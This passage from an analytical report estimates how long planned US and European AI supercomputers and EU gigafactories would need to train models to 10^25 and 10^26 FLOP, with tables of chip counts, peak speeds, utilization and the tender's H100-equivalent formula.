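The AI machines' advertised speeds are for 4-bit arithmetic, but they aren't all calculated the same way. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists Lux, which has a little over 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, at 40 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit and 20 in 8-bit. The 4-bit figure is about 10 petaFLOP/s per chip, four times the chip's dense BF16 peak of about 2.5, so it doesn't include sparsity. Dividing 40 exaFLOP/s by four gives Lux a BF16 peak of 10 exaFLOP/s.

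HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives a combined speed of 2,200 exaFLOP/s for Solstice and its smaller companion, Equinox. The two machines will have 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation of the B200, so each chip would need to deliver 20 petaFLOP/s. That is almost nine times the B200's dense BF16 peak of 2.25 petaFLOP/s, so the figure must be for 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. In dense BF16, the pair's peak is 248 exaFLOP/s. At 30% MFU, they would train at 74 exaFLOP/s, about a thirtieth of the advertised speed.

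Comparisons between machines can go wrong for the same reason. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, said that Lux would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Dividing Lux's 4-bit peak by El Capitan's 16.7 exaFLOP/s on a mixed-precision benchmark gives 2.4, the closest match among the published figures. In dense BF16, El Capitan's peak is 44 exaFLOP/s and Lux's is 10, so the older machine is more than four times as fast. The ratio is the same in 8-bit.

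These are the times at 30% MFU, with no interruptions:

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | BF16 peak (exaFLOP/s) | Status | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | 45,000 MI300A | 44 | running, classified | 8.7 days | 87 days |
| Tuolumne | Livermore | 4,608 MI300A | 4.5 | running, unclassified | 85 days | 2.3 years |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000 MI355X | 10 | running since autumn 2026 | 39 days | 386 days |
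| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Blackwell | 22.5 | original target was early 2026 | 17 days | 171 days |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Blackwell | 225 | no completion date | 1.7 days | 17 days |

### Lux

Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It entered the TOP500 in 14th place in November 2026, and a few days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live.

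Lux's LINPACK score of 0.221 exaFLOP/s is almost the same as that of Isambard-AI, ranked one place below it. But at 30% MFU, Lux would train models at 3.0 exaFLOP/s and Isambard-AI at 1.6, because the MI355X devotes more of its circuitry to low-precision arithmetic. Lux's chips may be a little harder to keep busy, because they are two and a half times as fast as Isambard-AI's, while each chip's network link, at 400 gigabits per second, is only twice as fast.

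The laboratory counts on 3.5 million node-hours a year from Lux. If all 500 nodes ran all year, they would provide 4.4 million, so about a fifth is presumably set aside for maintenance, idle time and permanent services. With eight accelerators per node, a run to 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 / (8 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 463,000 node-hours

Because AMD helped pay for Lux, Oak Ridge gives half of the machine's node-hours to the Genesis Mission and reserves the other half for paying partners, public or private, and for AMD's own development and testing. A run to 10^25 FLOP would use 26% of the Genesis Mission's yearly half, which is a lot for one project but not impossible. A run to 10^26 FLOP would use 4.6 million node-hours, which is more than the whole machine offers in a year and more than two and a half years of the Genesis Mission's half.

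A company could also buy time on Lux. Partners must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, which they can use for jobs of any size up to nearly the full machine. The minimum purchase would yield about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% MFU. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over two and a half times as much, for example 400 nodes for 48 days. Lux therefore offers outside developers the clearest route to 10^25 FLOP among the machines here, though as customers rather than research grant holders.

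### Equinox and Solstice

Equinox and Solstice will stand at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Construction of Equinox was to begin immediately, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. NVIDIA (2025) expected the machine to be available in the first half of 2026, which has now passed. Solstice was announced without a date, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. An undated Argonne page describes both systems as "in the planning stages".

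Equinox would be about as fast as JUPITER, with fewer than half as many chips. Solstice would be ten times as fast as Equinox and could reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half weeks if a run could use all 100,000 chips efficiently. At Reflection's 21% utilization for a mixture-of-experts model on a similar chip, the run would take 24 days. Failures would matter more, because one would occur about every half hour, and losing half an hour each time would double the total time.

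Researchers' share of Solstice is less clear. Verdict describes a public-private partnership in which industry contributes its own uses for the machine. Training large models is one of the stated purposes, so the mission is less of an obstacle than at Livermore. If the partners split the time equally, as on Lux, the public half would equal 50,000 chips running continuously and would need 3.4 days for 10^25 FLOP and 34 days for 10^26. A project with a twentieth of the whole machine would need 34 days for 10^25 and almost a year for 10^26.

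In the meantime, Oracle is to give the department access to its own computers with Blackwell chips and older Hopper chips such as the H100. A run could start there before either machine opens and continue at Argonne.

### Discovery, Mission, Vision and Doudna

Oak Ridge's next large machine, Discovery, will use AMD's MI430X chips, according to AMD, and StorageReview expects it in 2028. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two machines planned for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has ordered a machine called Doudna, also with Vera Rubin chips.

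How long these machines would need depends on how many chips the laboratories install. A machine would need about 1,900 chips as fast as Blackwell to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and about 19,000 to reach 10^26. Faster chips would lower both numbers in proportion. These counts assume that a single project uses all the chips for the full 90 days. If the project got only a sixth of the machine, the laboratory would have to install about 11,000 chips to reach 10^25 in the same time and about 114,000 to reach 10^26.

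## How long would the EuroHPC AI Factory machines need?

An AI Factory is a supercomputing site funded by the EU and national governments. It offers users an AI machine, data, courses and help from engineers. Most of the new machines are small. Four have published chip counts, and the largest of these, in Bologna, would need about three weeks at full capacity to reach 10^25 FLOP and seven months to reach 10^26. The other three would need between six and fourteen months to reach 10^25, longer than several of Europe's older supercomputers would take.

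### What EuroHPC has ordered

There are 19 AI Factories. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026), three rely on machines that were already running or on order: JUPITER in Germany, Alice Recoque in France and Daedalus in Greece. Barcelona is upgrading MareNostrum 5, and the other 15 sites get new machines. Another 13 sites, called Antennas, offer remote access and support without a machine of their own.

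EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) projects that the largest AI Factories will have about 25,000 accelerators each, roughly as many as JUPITER has. A gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The new machines announced so far have well under 25,000 each.

| System | Accelerators | Budget | Contract | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA, Bologna (successor to Leonardo) | over 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell | €290 million | April 2026 | on order |
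| MeluXina-AI, Luxembourg | 1,008 Nvidia Blackwell | €80 million | July 2026 | installation due to start in autumn |
| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | 860 Nvidia Blackwell | €55 million | March 2026 | due to open in the second half of 2026 |
| Mimer, Linköping | 400 Nvidia Blackwell | €29.8 million | April 2026 | installation due to start in 2026 |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Barcelona | Nvidia Blackwell, no published count | about €129 million | January 2026 | installation due to start in early 2026 |
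| LUMI-AI, Kajaani | AMD MI430X, no published count | €387.8 million | August 2026 | due in the second half of 2027 |
| Alice Recoque, near Paris | AMD MI430X, no official count | €354.8 million | November 2025 | under installation, opening in 2027 |
| Discoverer++, Sofia | no published chip or count | €54.2 million (estimate) | none by the end of August | planned for the end of 2026 |
| Gaia AI, Kraków | over 1,000, chip not named | nearly PLN 300 million (whole project) | none by the end of August | due in the second half of 2027 |

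The chip counts come from NVIDIA (2026), which lists IT4LIA and Mimer, and from EuroHPC JU's pages on MeluXina-AI and HammerHAI. EuroHPC JU's contract announcements give the budgets for IT4LIA, HammerHAI, Mimer and the MareNostrum 5 upgrade. The budgets cover delivery, installation and maintenance as well as the hardware.

LUMI-AI's contract was EuroHPC JU's sixth for an AI Factory, which left ten of the 16 new or upgraded machines without one at the end of August. One of the ten, Discoverer++, is scheduled for installation by the end of 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026). It will probably be late, because bids were due only in June and the earlier purchases took five to fifteen months from tender to contract. The tender for AI:AT, a machine in Vienna, closed in April, according to EuroHPC JU.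 The Czech centre in Ostrava had not yet bought its machine, KarolAIna, when Czech Technical University (2026) described the plan in May. Neither machine has a published chip count.

### MeluXina-AI, from order to training time

MeluXina-AI is a good example of a mid-size AI Factory machine. EuroHPC JU chose Luxembourg as a site in December 2024, opened the tender in February 2026 and signed the contract on 22 July. The supplier, E4 Computer Engineering, will install 252 nodes with four Blackwell GPUs each:

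252 × 4 = 1,008 GPUs

The announcement gives an "AI peak performance of over 20 Exaflops" without naming a number format. That is about 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU, so, like the figure for Solstice, it must be a 4-bit speed with sparsity. The GPU in these nodes is the B200, according to HammerHAI's specification, and its dense BF16 peak is 2,250 teraFLOP/s. At 30% MFU, the whole machine would train at

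1,008 × 2,250 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.68 exaFLOP/s

which is about a thirtieth of the advertised speed. The time to the European threshold is then

10^25 / (6.8 × 10^17) ≈ 1.47 × 10^7 seconds, or 170 days

The advertised speed implies a slightly higher BF16 peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s, which would shorten the run to 153 days. Lower utilization would matter more. At the 21% utilization that Reflection reported for its Beam model on a similar chip, the run would take 243 days. With 30% utilization and 85% availability, it would take 200 days.

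The run needs 4.1 million of the 8.8 million accelerator-hours that MeluXina-AI can supply in a year. If the machine lasts five years, 170 days of use account for about €7.5 million of the €80 million budget, excluding electricity and most staff costs. Giving one project nearly half of a year's capacity would be hard to justify at a site meant primarily for start-ups and small companies.

HammerHAI's schedule allows four to nine months from contract to opening. If MeluXina-AI takes about as long and a run starts in April 2027, the run would finish in September 2027 at the earliest, almost three years after Luxembourg's selection.

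Another EuroHPC JU page lists more than 2,100 accelerators for MeluXina-AI. That figure may come from an earlier plan based on an older chip, because 1,008 B200s have about the same peak speed as 2,290 H100s. If the machine did have 2,100 B200s, it would need 82 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### Which machines can reach 10^25 FLOP within a year?

At the reference rate, a machine needs about 1,070 H100-equivalents to perform 10^25 FLOP in 365 days. That is 470 B200s, or 3,390 of the older A100s. It needs ten times as many to perform 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

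The table ranks the new machines with published counts alongside four EuroHPC machines that are already running. It assumes that each run uses the whole machine at 30% MFU without interruption.

| System | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | 18,200 | 21 days | 214 days |
| Leonardo, Bologna (running) | 5,060 | 77 days | 2.1 years |
| LUMI, Kajaani (running) | 4,610 | 85 days | 2.3 years |
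| MareNostrum 5, Barcelona (running) | 4,480 | 87 days | 2.4 years |
| MeluXina-AI | 2,290 | 170 days | 4.7 years |
| HammerHAI | 1,960 | 199 days | 5.5 years |
| Arrhenius, Linköping (running) | 1,530 | 255 days | 7.0 years |
| *One-year minimum* | *1,070* | *365 days* | *10 years* |
| Mimer | 910 | 429 days | 11.7 years |

Only Mimer would take less than a year, finishing in 322 days at 40% utilization. But using an entire national machine for that long is hardly more practical than using it for 14 months. Mimer will be smaller than Arrhenius, a general-purpose supercomputer with 1,528 GH200s on the same Swedish campus.

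HammerHAI and MeluXina-AI have less margin than the table suggests. If they averaged 17% of peak, as the larger Apertus 1.5 model did on Alps, the minimum would rise to about 1,890 H100-equivalents, which HammerHAI would barely exceed.

The older machines do surprisingly well because they have many chips. EuroHPC JU lists Leonardo with 13,824 custom A100 GPUs and up to 10 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit. That is 723 teraFLOP/s per GPU, more than twice the A100's dense peak, so the figure must include sparsity and the table uses half of it. Leonardo might need less than 77 days, since the small language models in *Open-sci-ref-0.02* reached 50% to 64% of peak on A100s. It would need 46 days at 50%. LUMI has 2,978 nodes with four MI250Xs each, according to LUMI's *GPU nodes*. Its time would rise to 115 days at the 22% of peak that Frontier reached with the same chip in its largest test. BSC's *MareNostrum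 5* lists 1,120 nodes with four Hopper GPUs each, and the table assumes that these match the standard H100.

Other sites have far less computing power for now. Discoverer in Bulgaria has 32 H200s and would need 33 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Vega in Slovenia, with 240 A100s, would need 14 years. Both are useful for fine-tuning and small models.

EuroHPC JU's slides don't give a separate GH200 count for Daedalus, the Greek machine. The January update lists a combined 27,104 GH200s for JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius. Subtracting Arrhenius's 1,528 and between 23,500 and 24,000 for JUPITER leaves roughly 1,600 to 2,000 for Daedalus, which would then need six to eight months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

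### Estimates for machines without a published count

**MareNostrum 5's upgrade** alone would need about 77 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 2.1 years to reach 10^26, if the 20 exaFLOP/s that NVIDIA gives for training is an 8-bit peak with sparsity. The dense BF16 peak would then be a quarter of that, 5 exaFLOP/s. NVIDIA seems to have calculated IT4LIA's training figure this way. It gives 82 exaFLOP/s for training and 164 for inference, or about 10 and 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which match the chip's 8-bit and 4-bit peaks with sparsity. The estimate for the upgrade implies roughly 2,200 GPUs at about €58,000 each. That price is plausible, since HammerHAI, Mimer and MeluXina-AI cost between €64,000 and €79,000 per GPU and the much larger IT4LIA about €36,000.

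**Alice Recoque** would have 6,768 MI430X GPUs, according to an unofficial count in *SC25*, an analysis by the chip-design website Chips and Cheese. The figure comes from multiplying 94 racks by 18 nodes and four GPUs. EuroHPC JU's description of the machine doesn't give the chip's dense BF16 peak. If it only equals that of AMD's MI355X, about 2,500 teraFLOP/s, Alice Recoque would need 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 228 to reach 10^26. A chip twice as fast would halve both times. CEA's *Exascale computing and Alice Recoque at TGCC* gives 2027 as the expected year for user access, and GENCI, the French agency that manages the project, expects the machine to start in the second half of that year.

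**LUMI-AI** is harder to estimate. In *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, CSC promises ten times LUMI's AI capacity but doesn't specify the number format. LUMI needs 85 days for 10^25 FLOP, so a tenfold increase in BF16 would mean 8.5 days. But LUMI's chips have no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so CSC may be comparing LUMI-AI's 8-bit speed with LUMI's 16-bit speed. In that case, LUMI-AI would be only about five times as fast in BF16 and would need 17 days. If CSC is using LUMI-AI's 4-bit speed, it would need 34 days.

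The longer times are more likely. CSC expects LUMI-AI to have nearly twice LUMI's capacity for conventional simulations, or about 0.75 exaFLOP/s in 64-bit. Alice Recoque should exceed 1 exaFLOP/s with the same chip, so LUMI-AI will probably have around 5,000 GPUs. Each would need a BF16 peak of about 9 petaFLOP/s to make the machine ten times as fast as LUMI in that format. That is three and a half times the peak of the MI355X, which is a lot to expect from a chip AMD also designed for 64-bit simulations. LUMI-AI would need 17 to 34 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and six to eleven months to reach 10^26.

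Estimates for **the smaller machines** are rough. Discoverer++'s budget would buy between 680 and 1,500 B200s at the prices other sites paid, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in four to eight months. Cyfronet's *Gaia AI Factory* mentions over a thousand GPUs for the machine in Kraków. A thousand B200s would need 171 days, while a thousand H100s would need 390, more than a year. Leonardo is also getting an upgrade called LISA, which slides published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, put at 5 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit. LISA would need about five months if that is a dense figure and ten if it includes sparsity.

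### Could several sites share one run?

MeluXina-AI, HammerHAI and Mimer have 2,268 GPUs between them. Working as one machine, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 76 days. Adding all three to IT4LIA would help much less, cutting its time from 21 days to 17. Joining sites therefore makes most sense for machines of similar size.

EuroHPC JU plans to run the AI Factories as a "federated network", which mainly means that users can get access and share resources across borders. Splitting a single training run across sites is much harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging results.

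Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with 70 billion parameters. To keep the copies identical, each site has to send the other a correction for every parameter after every batch. At two bytes per correction, that is 140 gigabytes in each direction. A connection of 100 gigabits per second would take

140 × 10^9 × 8 / (100 × 10^9) ≈ 11 seconds

Training Apertus 70B on 4,096 chips took about 5.7 seconds per update. Splitting a run of that speed between two sites would slow it to about half, even if the chips kept computing during the transfer. By comparison, a single JUPITER node has links totalling 800 gigabits per second.

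A faster connection solves much of this. Vega has six 100-gigabit links to other computing centres, according to EuroHPC JU. If a run had exclusive use of all six, the exchange would take about two seconds, short enough to overlap with the computing. But a centre's links also carry other users' data, and the run would need the same capacity at both ends for months.

Distance is a smaller obstacle, provided that each site holds a complete copy of the model. A signal takes about 2 milliseconds to cross 400 kilometres of fibre, roughly the distance between JUPITER and Alice Recoque. This delay is negligible if it occurs once per update. Splitting individual layers between the two sites would severely slow training, because chips that share a layer exchange results many times within each update.

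Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, in several data centres at once, synchronising copies of the model over its own network. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had also trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, probably with more compute than Gemini Ultra, but it didn't publish the number of chips. Public centres don't own a network like Google's, so they would more likely need a method that sends less data between sites.

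One such method is DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred updates without contacting the others. The sites then average their changes, apply the result to a shared model and start again from there. In the original experiments, eight copies that synchronised every 500 updates produced about as good a model as conventional training. With 500 updates between exchanges, the 11-second transfer above would happen only about once every 48 minutes and would take up less than half a percent of the time.

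Those experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The model trained on a trillion tokens, and the chips spent 83% of their time computing when the run spanned continents. But by the rule of thumb, the run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold.

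Synchronising less often mainly reduces the model's quality. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them works less well as their number grows or the gaps get longer. A joint run could therefore cross the threshold on schedule but produce a weaker model, as could a run with oversized batches on JUPITER. The sites also differ in speed. Mimer would finish about 230 updates in the time HammerHAI finished 500, so the team would have to give Mimer smaller batches or let it do fewer updates.

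The most ambitious European plan involves JUPITER and Alice Recoque. According to EuroHPC JU's description of the German AI Factories, Jülich will work with AI Factory France to train leading models on both machines and to develop federated learning, in which sites train on their own data and share only the changes to the model. The description includes no test results, and Alice Recoque won't open until 2027. With the estimate of 6,768 GPUs, the pair could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 10 days and 10^26 in about 95, if linking them didn't slow training. The team would also have to make Nvidia and AMD software produce matching results. MeluXina-AI may offer an easier first test, because its two sites, in towns about 30 kilometres apart, will use the same hardware.

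Sites can also take turns training a model. A full checkpoint of the larger Apertus model is about 1.2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link could move in under two minutes, and its 63 terabytes of training data would take about an hour and a half. A project could train for 85 days on MeluXina-AI and then 100 days on HammerHAI, which has the same kind of node, and reach 10^25 FLOP after 185 days of computing. That is slower than using both at once, but neither machine would be occupied for more than 100 days, and the training method would stay the same.

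## How long would a 100,000-accelerator gigafactory need?

A site with 100,000 real H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 4 days and 10^26 in about 39. But the EU counts its planned gigafactories in "H100-equivalents", a unit in which chips count for more if they are faster at 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. A site could meet the 100,000 minimum with fewer than 14,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and would then need about 7 days to reach 10^25 in 16-bit training and about 70 to reach 10^26. No site of this size is likely to exist before 2029, and public bodies will buy only a small part of its time.

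### What the EU is ordering

A gigafactory is a very large AI data centre that an industry-led consortium will build and run. The EU and national governments will then buy computing time from it. EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July 2026. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides the competition into two lots.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
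|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU payment per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU payment per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The tender uses JUPITER as its reference point and lists it at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium site would therefore open at about JUPITER's size and grow to three times that.

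Only phase 1 has secure funding. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the firm EU commitment is about €1 billion for all seven sites. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have yet to agree on. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. If the phase 2 money doesn't arrive, the owners will have to pay for the expansion themselves or keep the sites at the smaller size.

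A consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to open the site, and up to 12 months to expand it once phase 2 funds are available. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for selecting the winners, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening. A consortium that signs in spring 2027 and uses all 18 months would open in autumn 2028. Expansion to 100,000 units could follow in 2029 if the new budget provides the money promptly.

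### Who is bidding

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the EU had moved it to 3 December after receiving no offers. Bidders for large contracts often submit in the last few days, so the absence of offers isn't strong evidence of a lack of interest. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline again, for medium sites only, so that governments could finish their budget procedures. A site can't win without a firm financial commitment from its host country.

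The deadline for large sites has now passed, but EuroHPC JU hasn't announced how many bids it received. Several groups had said that they would take part:

- **Spain** planned a site at Móra la Nova in Catalonia. The group includes Telefónica, the construction company ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026), which doubted in September that it could meet the EU's deadlines. By mid-November the Catalan government had approved the sale of the land, and the project was due in Brussels by 3 December, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).
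- **AI Gigafactory Northern** is a group of five companies, including Nokia and the Swedish telecoms operator Telia. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that it would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.
- **Polarise**, a cloud company in Düsseldorf, intended to bid as part of a consortium, according to Polarise (2026).

Deutsche Telekom hasn't decided whether to build. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company would build in Bavaria if it went ahead, but that its investors couldn't finance the project on the current terms (Bernhard, *Ausverkauft*).

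### One gigafactory on several sites

A gigafactory can be split across sites, which affects how fast it can train a single model. The tender requires at least one site with 75,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. A large gigafactory can put the remaining 25,000 elsewhere in the same country, or in other countries with one site per country. A training run that stays on the main site may therefore have only 75,000 H100-equivalents, in which case a run that would take 3.9 days on all 100,000 takes 5.2 days.

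If all of a gigafactory's sites are in one country, the EU buys computing time only at the largest, but if they are in several countries, it buys time in each. In the tender's example, a gigafactory has 40,000 units in one country and 10,000 in another, and the EU spends four fifths of its money at the larger site and the rest at the smaller. A public project would then have to split its run between the sites, or move it from one to the other, to use all the time the EU had bought.

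AI Gigafactory Northern, which involves four countries, would face this problem. It could still qualify, but only if one of its sites reached 75,000 units.

### Times if the units were real H100s

With every chip busy and no interruptions, the times in days would be:

| H100s | 10^25 at 30% | 10^26 at 20% | 10^26 at 30% | 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (medium site, phase 1) | 16 | 234 | 156 | 117 |
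| 40,000 (large site, phase 1) | 9.8 | 146 | 98 | 73 |
| 75,000 (medium site, phase 2) | 5.2 | 78 | 52 | 39 |
| 100,000 (large site, phase 2) | 3.9 | 59 | 39 | 29 |

Every site could pass the European threshold in less than three weeks. In phase 2, every site could reach 10^26 FLOP within three months, even at 20% utilization.

However, no consortium will build a gigafactory from H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The tender calls for the latest chips and uses the H100 only to compare them, so the actual training time depends on how the tender converts those chips into H100 equivalents.

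### How the tender defines an H100-equivalent

An annex to the tender sets out the conversion. It gives each chip a score for every number format p that the chip supports:

P[p] = 1 / (1 / (I[p] × BW / f) + 1 / C[p])

- C[p] is the chip's computing speed in that format.
- BW is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its main memory.
- I[p] is the number of operations per byte read. It is 0.125 for 32-bit numbers and doubles each time the format halves in length, up to 1 for 4-bit numbers.
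- f is a constant, 0.001.

The formula combines the limits on how fast the chip can calculate and how fast its memory can supply numbers. Dividing by f multiplies the bandwidth by 1,000, which amounts to assuming the chip reuses each number many times before fetching another.

An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. Its BF16 score, in trillions of operations per second, is

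0.25 × 3.35 / 0.001 = 837.5

1 / (1/837.5 + 1/989) ≈ 453

The annex then multiplies each format's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The table shows this calculation for the H100 and the B200. The B200 has a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes per second and dense peaks of 2,250 teraFLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in 8-bit and 9,000 in 4-bit.

| Format | Weight | H100 score | H100, weighted | B200 score | B200, weighted |
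|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5% | 58 | 3 | 70 | 3 |
| 16-bit (BF16 and FP16) | 35% | 453 | 159 | 1,059 | 371 |
| 8-bit (floating-point and integer) | 37.5% | 907 | 340 | 2,118 | 794 |
| 4-bit floating-point | 11.25% | 0 | 0 | 4,235 | 476 |
| 4-bit integer | 11.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 502 | | 1,645 |

The H100 total is within 0.2% of the annex's baseline of 501.08, so EuroHPC JU almost certainly used these inputs. The annex calls for sustained speeds from bidders, but its baseline matches the peak speeds on the datasheet. By this measure, a B200 is worth 1,645 / 501.08 ≈ 3.3 H100s, but in BF16 it is only 2,250 / 989 ≈ 2.3 times as fast.

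Nearly all of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The H100 has no 4-bit hardware and scores zero there, so all of a newer chip's 4-bit performance counts as a gain. Without the 4-bit row, the B200 would score 2.33, almost the same as its advantage in BF16.

The weights also favour low precision more than they seem to, because they apply to raw speeds, which are much higher in the shorter formats. Although 16-bit arithmetic has a weight of 35%, it contributes less than a quarter of the B200's total.

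This is a reasonable way to value a site that mostly runs finished models, because inference can often use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. It is less suitable for training, where the practical gains from short formats have been much smaller than advertised. The formula also omits the network between chips, which strongly affects training speed. The tender awards points for training benchmarks, including how well performance scales with more chips, but those points don't change the number of H100-equivalents.

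### Training times with the chips bidders might buy

The tender lists scores for common chips. The next table shows how many of each would make up 100,000 units and how long they would need at 30% of their dense BF16 peak.

| Chip | Score in the tender | BF16 speed relative to an H100 | Chips for 100,000 units | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 3.9 days | 39 days |
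| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 2.28 | 31,250 | 5.5 days | 55 days |
| Nvidia GB200, in a 72-GPU rack | 3.44 | 2.53 | 29,100 | 5.3 days | 53 days |
| Nvidia GB300, in a 72-GPU rack | 4.55 | 2.53 | 22,000 | 7.0 days | 70 days |
| Nvidia Rubin | 7.27 | 4.04 | 13,800 | 7.0 days | 70 days |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 2.53 | 43,100 | 3.6 days | 36 days |

In the tender, a B200 counts as 3.20 H100-equivalents, slightly below the calculated 3.3. A memory bandwidth of 7.7 terabytes per second instead of 8 would explain most of the gap. With B200s, 16-bit training would take 1.4 times as long as estimated from the number of H100-equivalents.

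The formula also reproduces the scores of the GB200 and Rubin almost exactly. Rubin is the more likely choice for a site that opens in late 2028, and it has the larger gap between its score and its 16-bit performance. Nvidia specifies 35,000 teraFLOP/s for 4-bit training but only 4,000 in BF16, so a Rubin chip counts as more than seven H100s but does the 16-bit work of four. Training in BF16 would therefore take 1.8 times as long as an estimate based on the headline number.

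Two of the tender's scores don't match what the formula gives from datasheet figures. AMD's MI355X has nearly the same datasheet speeds and memory bandwidth as the GB200, and the formula gives both about 3.4, but the tender lists the MI355X at 2.32. The tender scores the GB300 rack's GPU at 4.55, although the formula gives about 2.9 and the nearly identical B300 is listed at 3.02. The tender doesn't show its inputs for the MI355X or the GB300. Bidders can't contest the method, so the choice of chip could change the real training speed of a "100,000-unit" site by a factor of two.

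The same correction applies to the smaller sites. These are the times in days for 10^25 FLOP, and 10^26 takes ten times as long:

| Minimum size (H100-equivalents) | Real H100s | B200s | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| 40,000 | 9.8 | 14 | 18 |
| 75,000 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

A large gigafactory that opened in 2028 with the minimum number of Rubin chips would have only about 5,500. In 16-bit training it would be slightly slower than JUPITER, which opened in 2025. A medium gigafactory would be little more than half as fast as JUPITER.

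### Why the real sites could be faster

Fewer chips also mean fewer failures. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a run to 10^25 FLOP would have about 190 failures on H100s. On Rubin chips, it would use a quarter as many chip-hours and have about 47 failures. If each failure delayed the run by half an hour, the H100 site would need 7.9 days and the Rubin site 8.0, so the Rubin site would be almost as fast. This assumes that Rubin chips are as reliable as H100s, which may not be true in their first year. A team that recovered from failures within minutes would still finish much sooner on the H100s.

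The sites may also be much larger than the minimum. In phase 2, a large site needs enough power for 150 megawatts of computing equipment, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is about what a real H100 uses with its share of the server. The same 150 megawatts would give 13,800 Rubin chips 11 kilowatts each, several times what they need. A bidder can justify a lower capacity, but one that builds the full 150 megawatts will want to fill it. At roughly 3 kilowatts per chip, the site could hold 50,000 Rubin chips and would need about 2 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 19 days to reach 10^26.

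The expected cost is also more consistent with a larger site. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. The AI Factory machines cost €36,000 to €79,000 per Blackwell GPU, and at those prices 31,250 B200s would cost only €1.1 billion to €2.5 billion. The building and power supply would add to that, but probably wouldn't account for all of the difference.

Bidders have little incentive to build more than 100,000 accelerators. Doubling a large site to 200,000 in phase 2 adds 5 points out of 100 to a bid's final score and doesn't raise the EU's maximum payment. The size will depend mainly on how many paying customers a consortium expects.

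### How much time the public will buy

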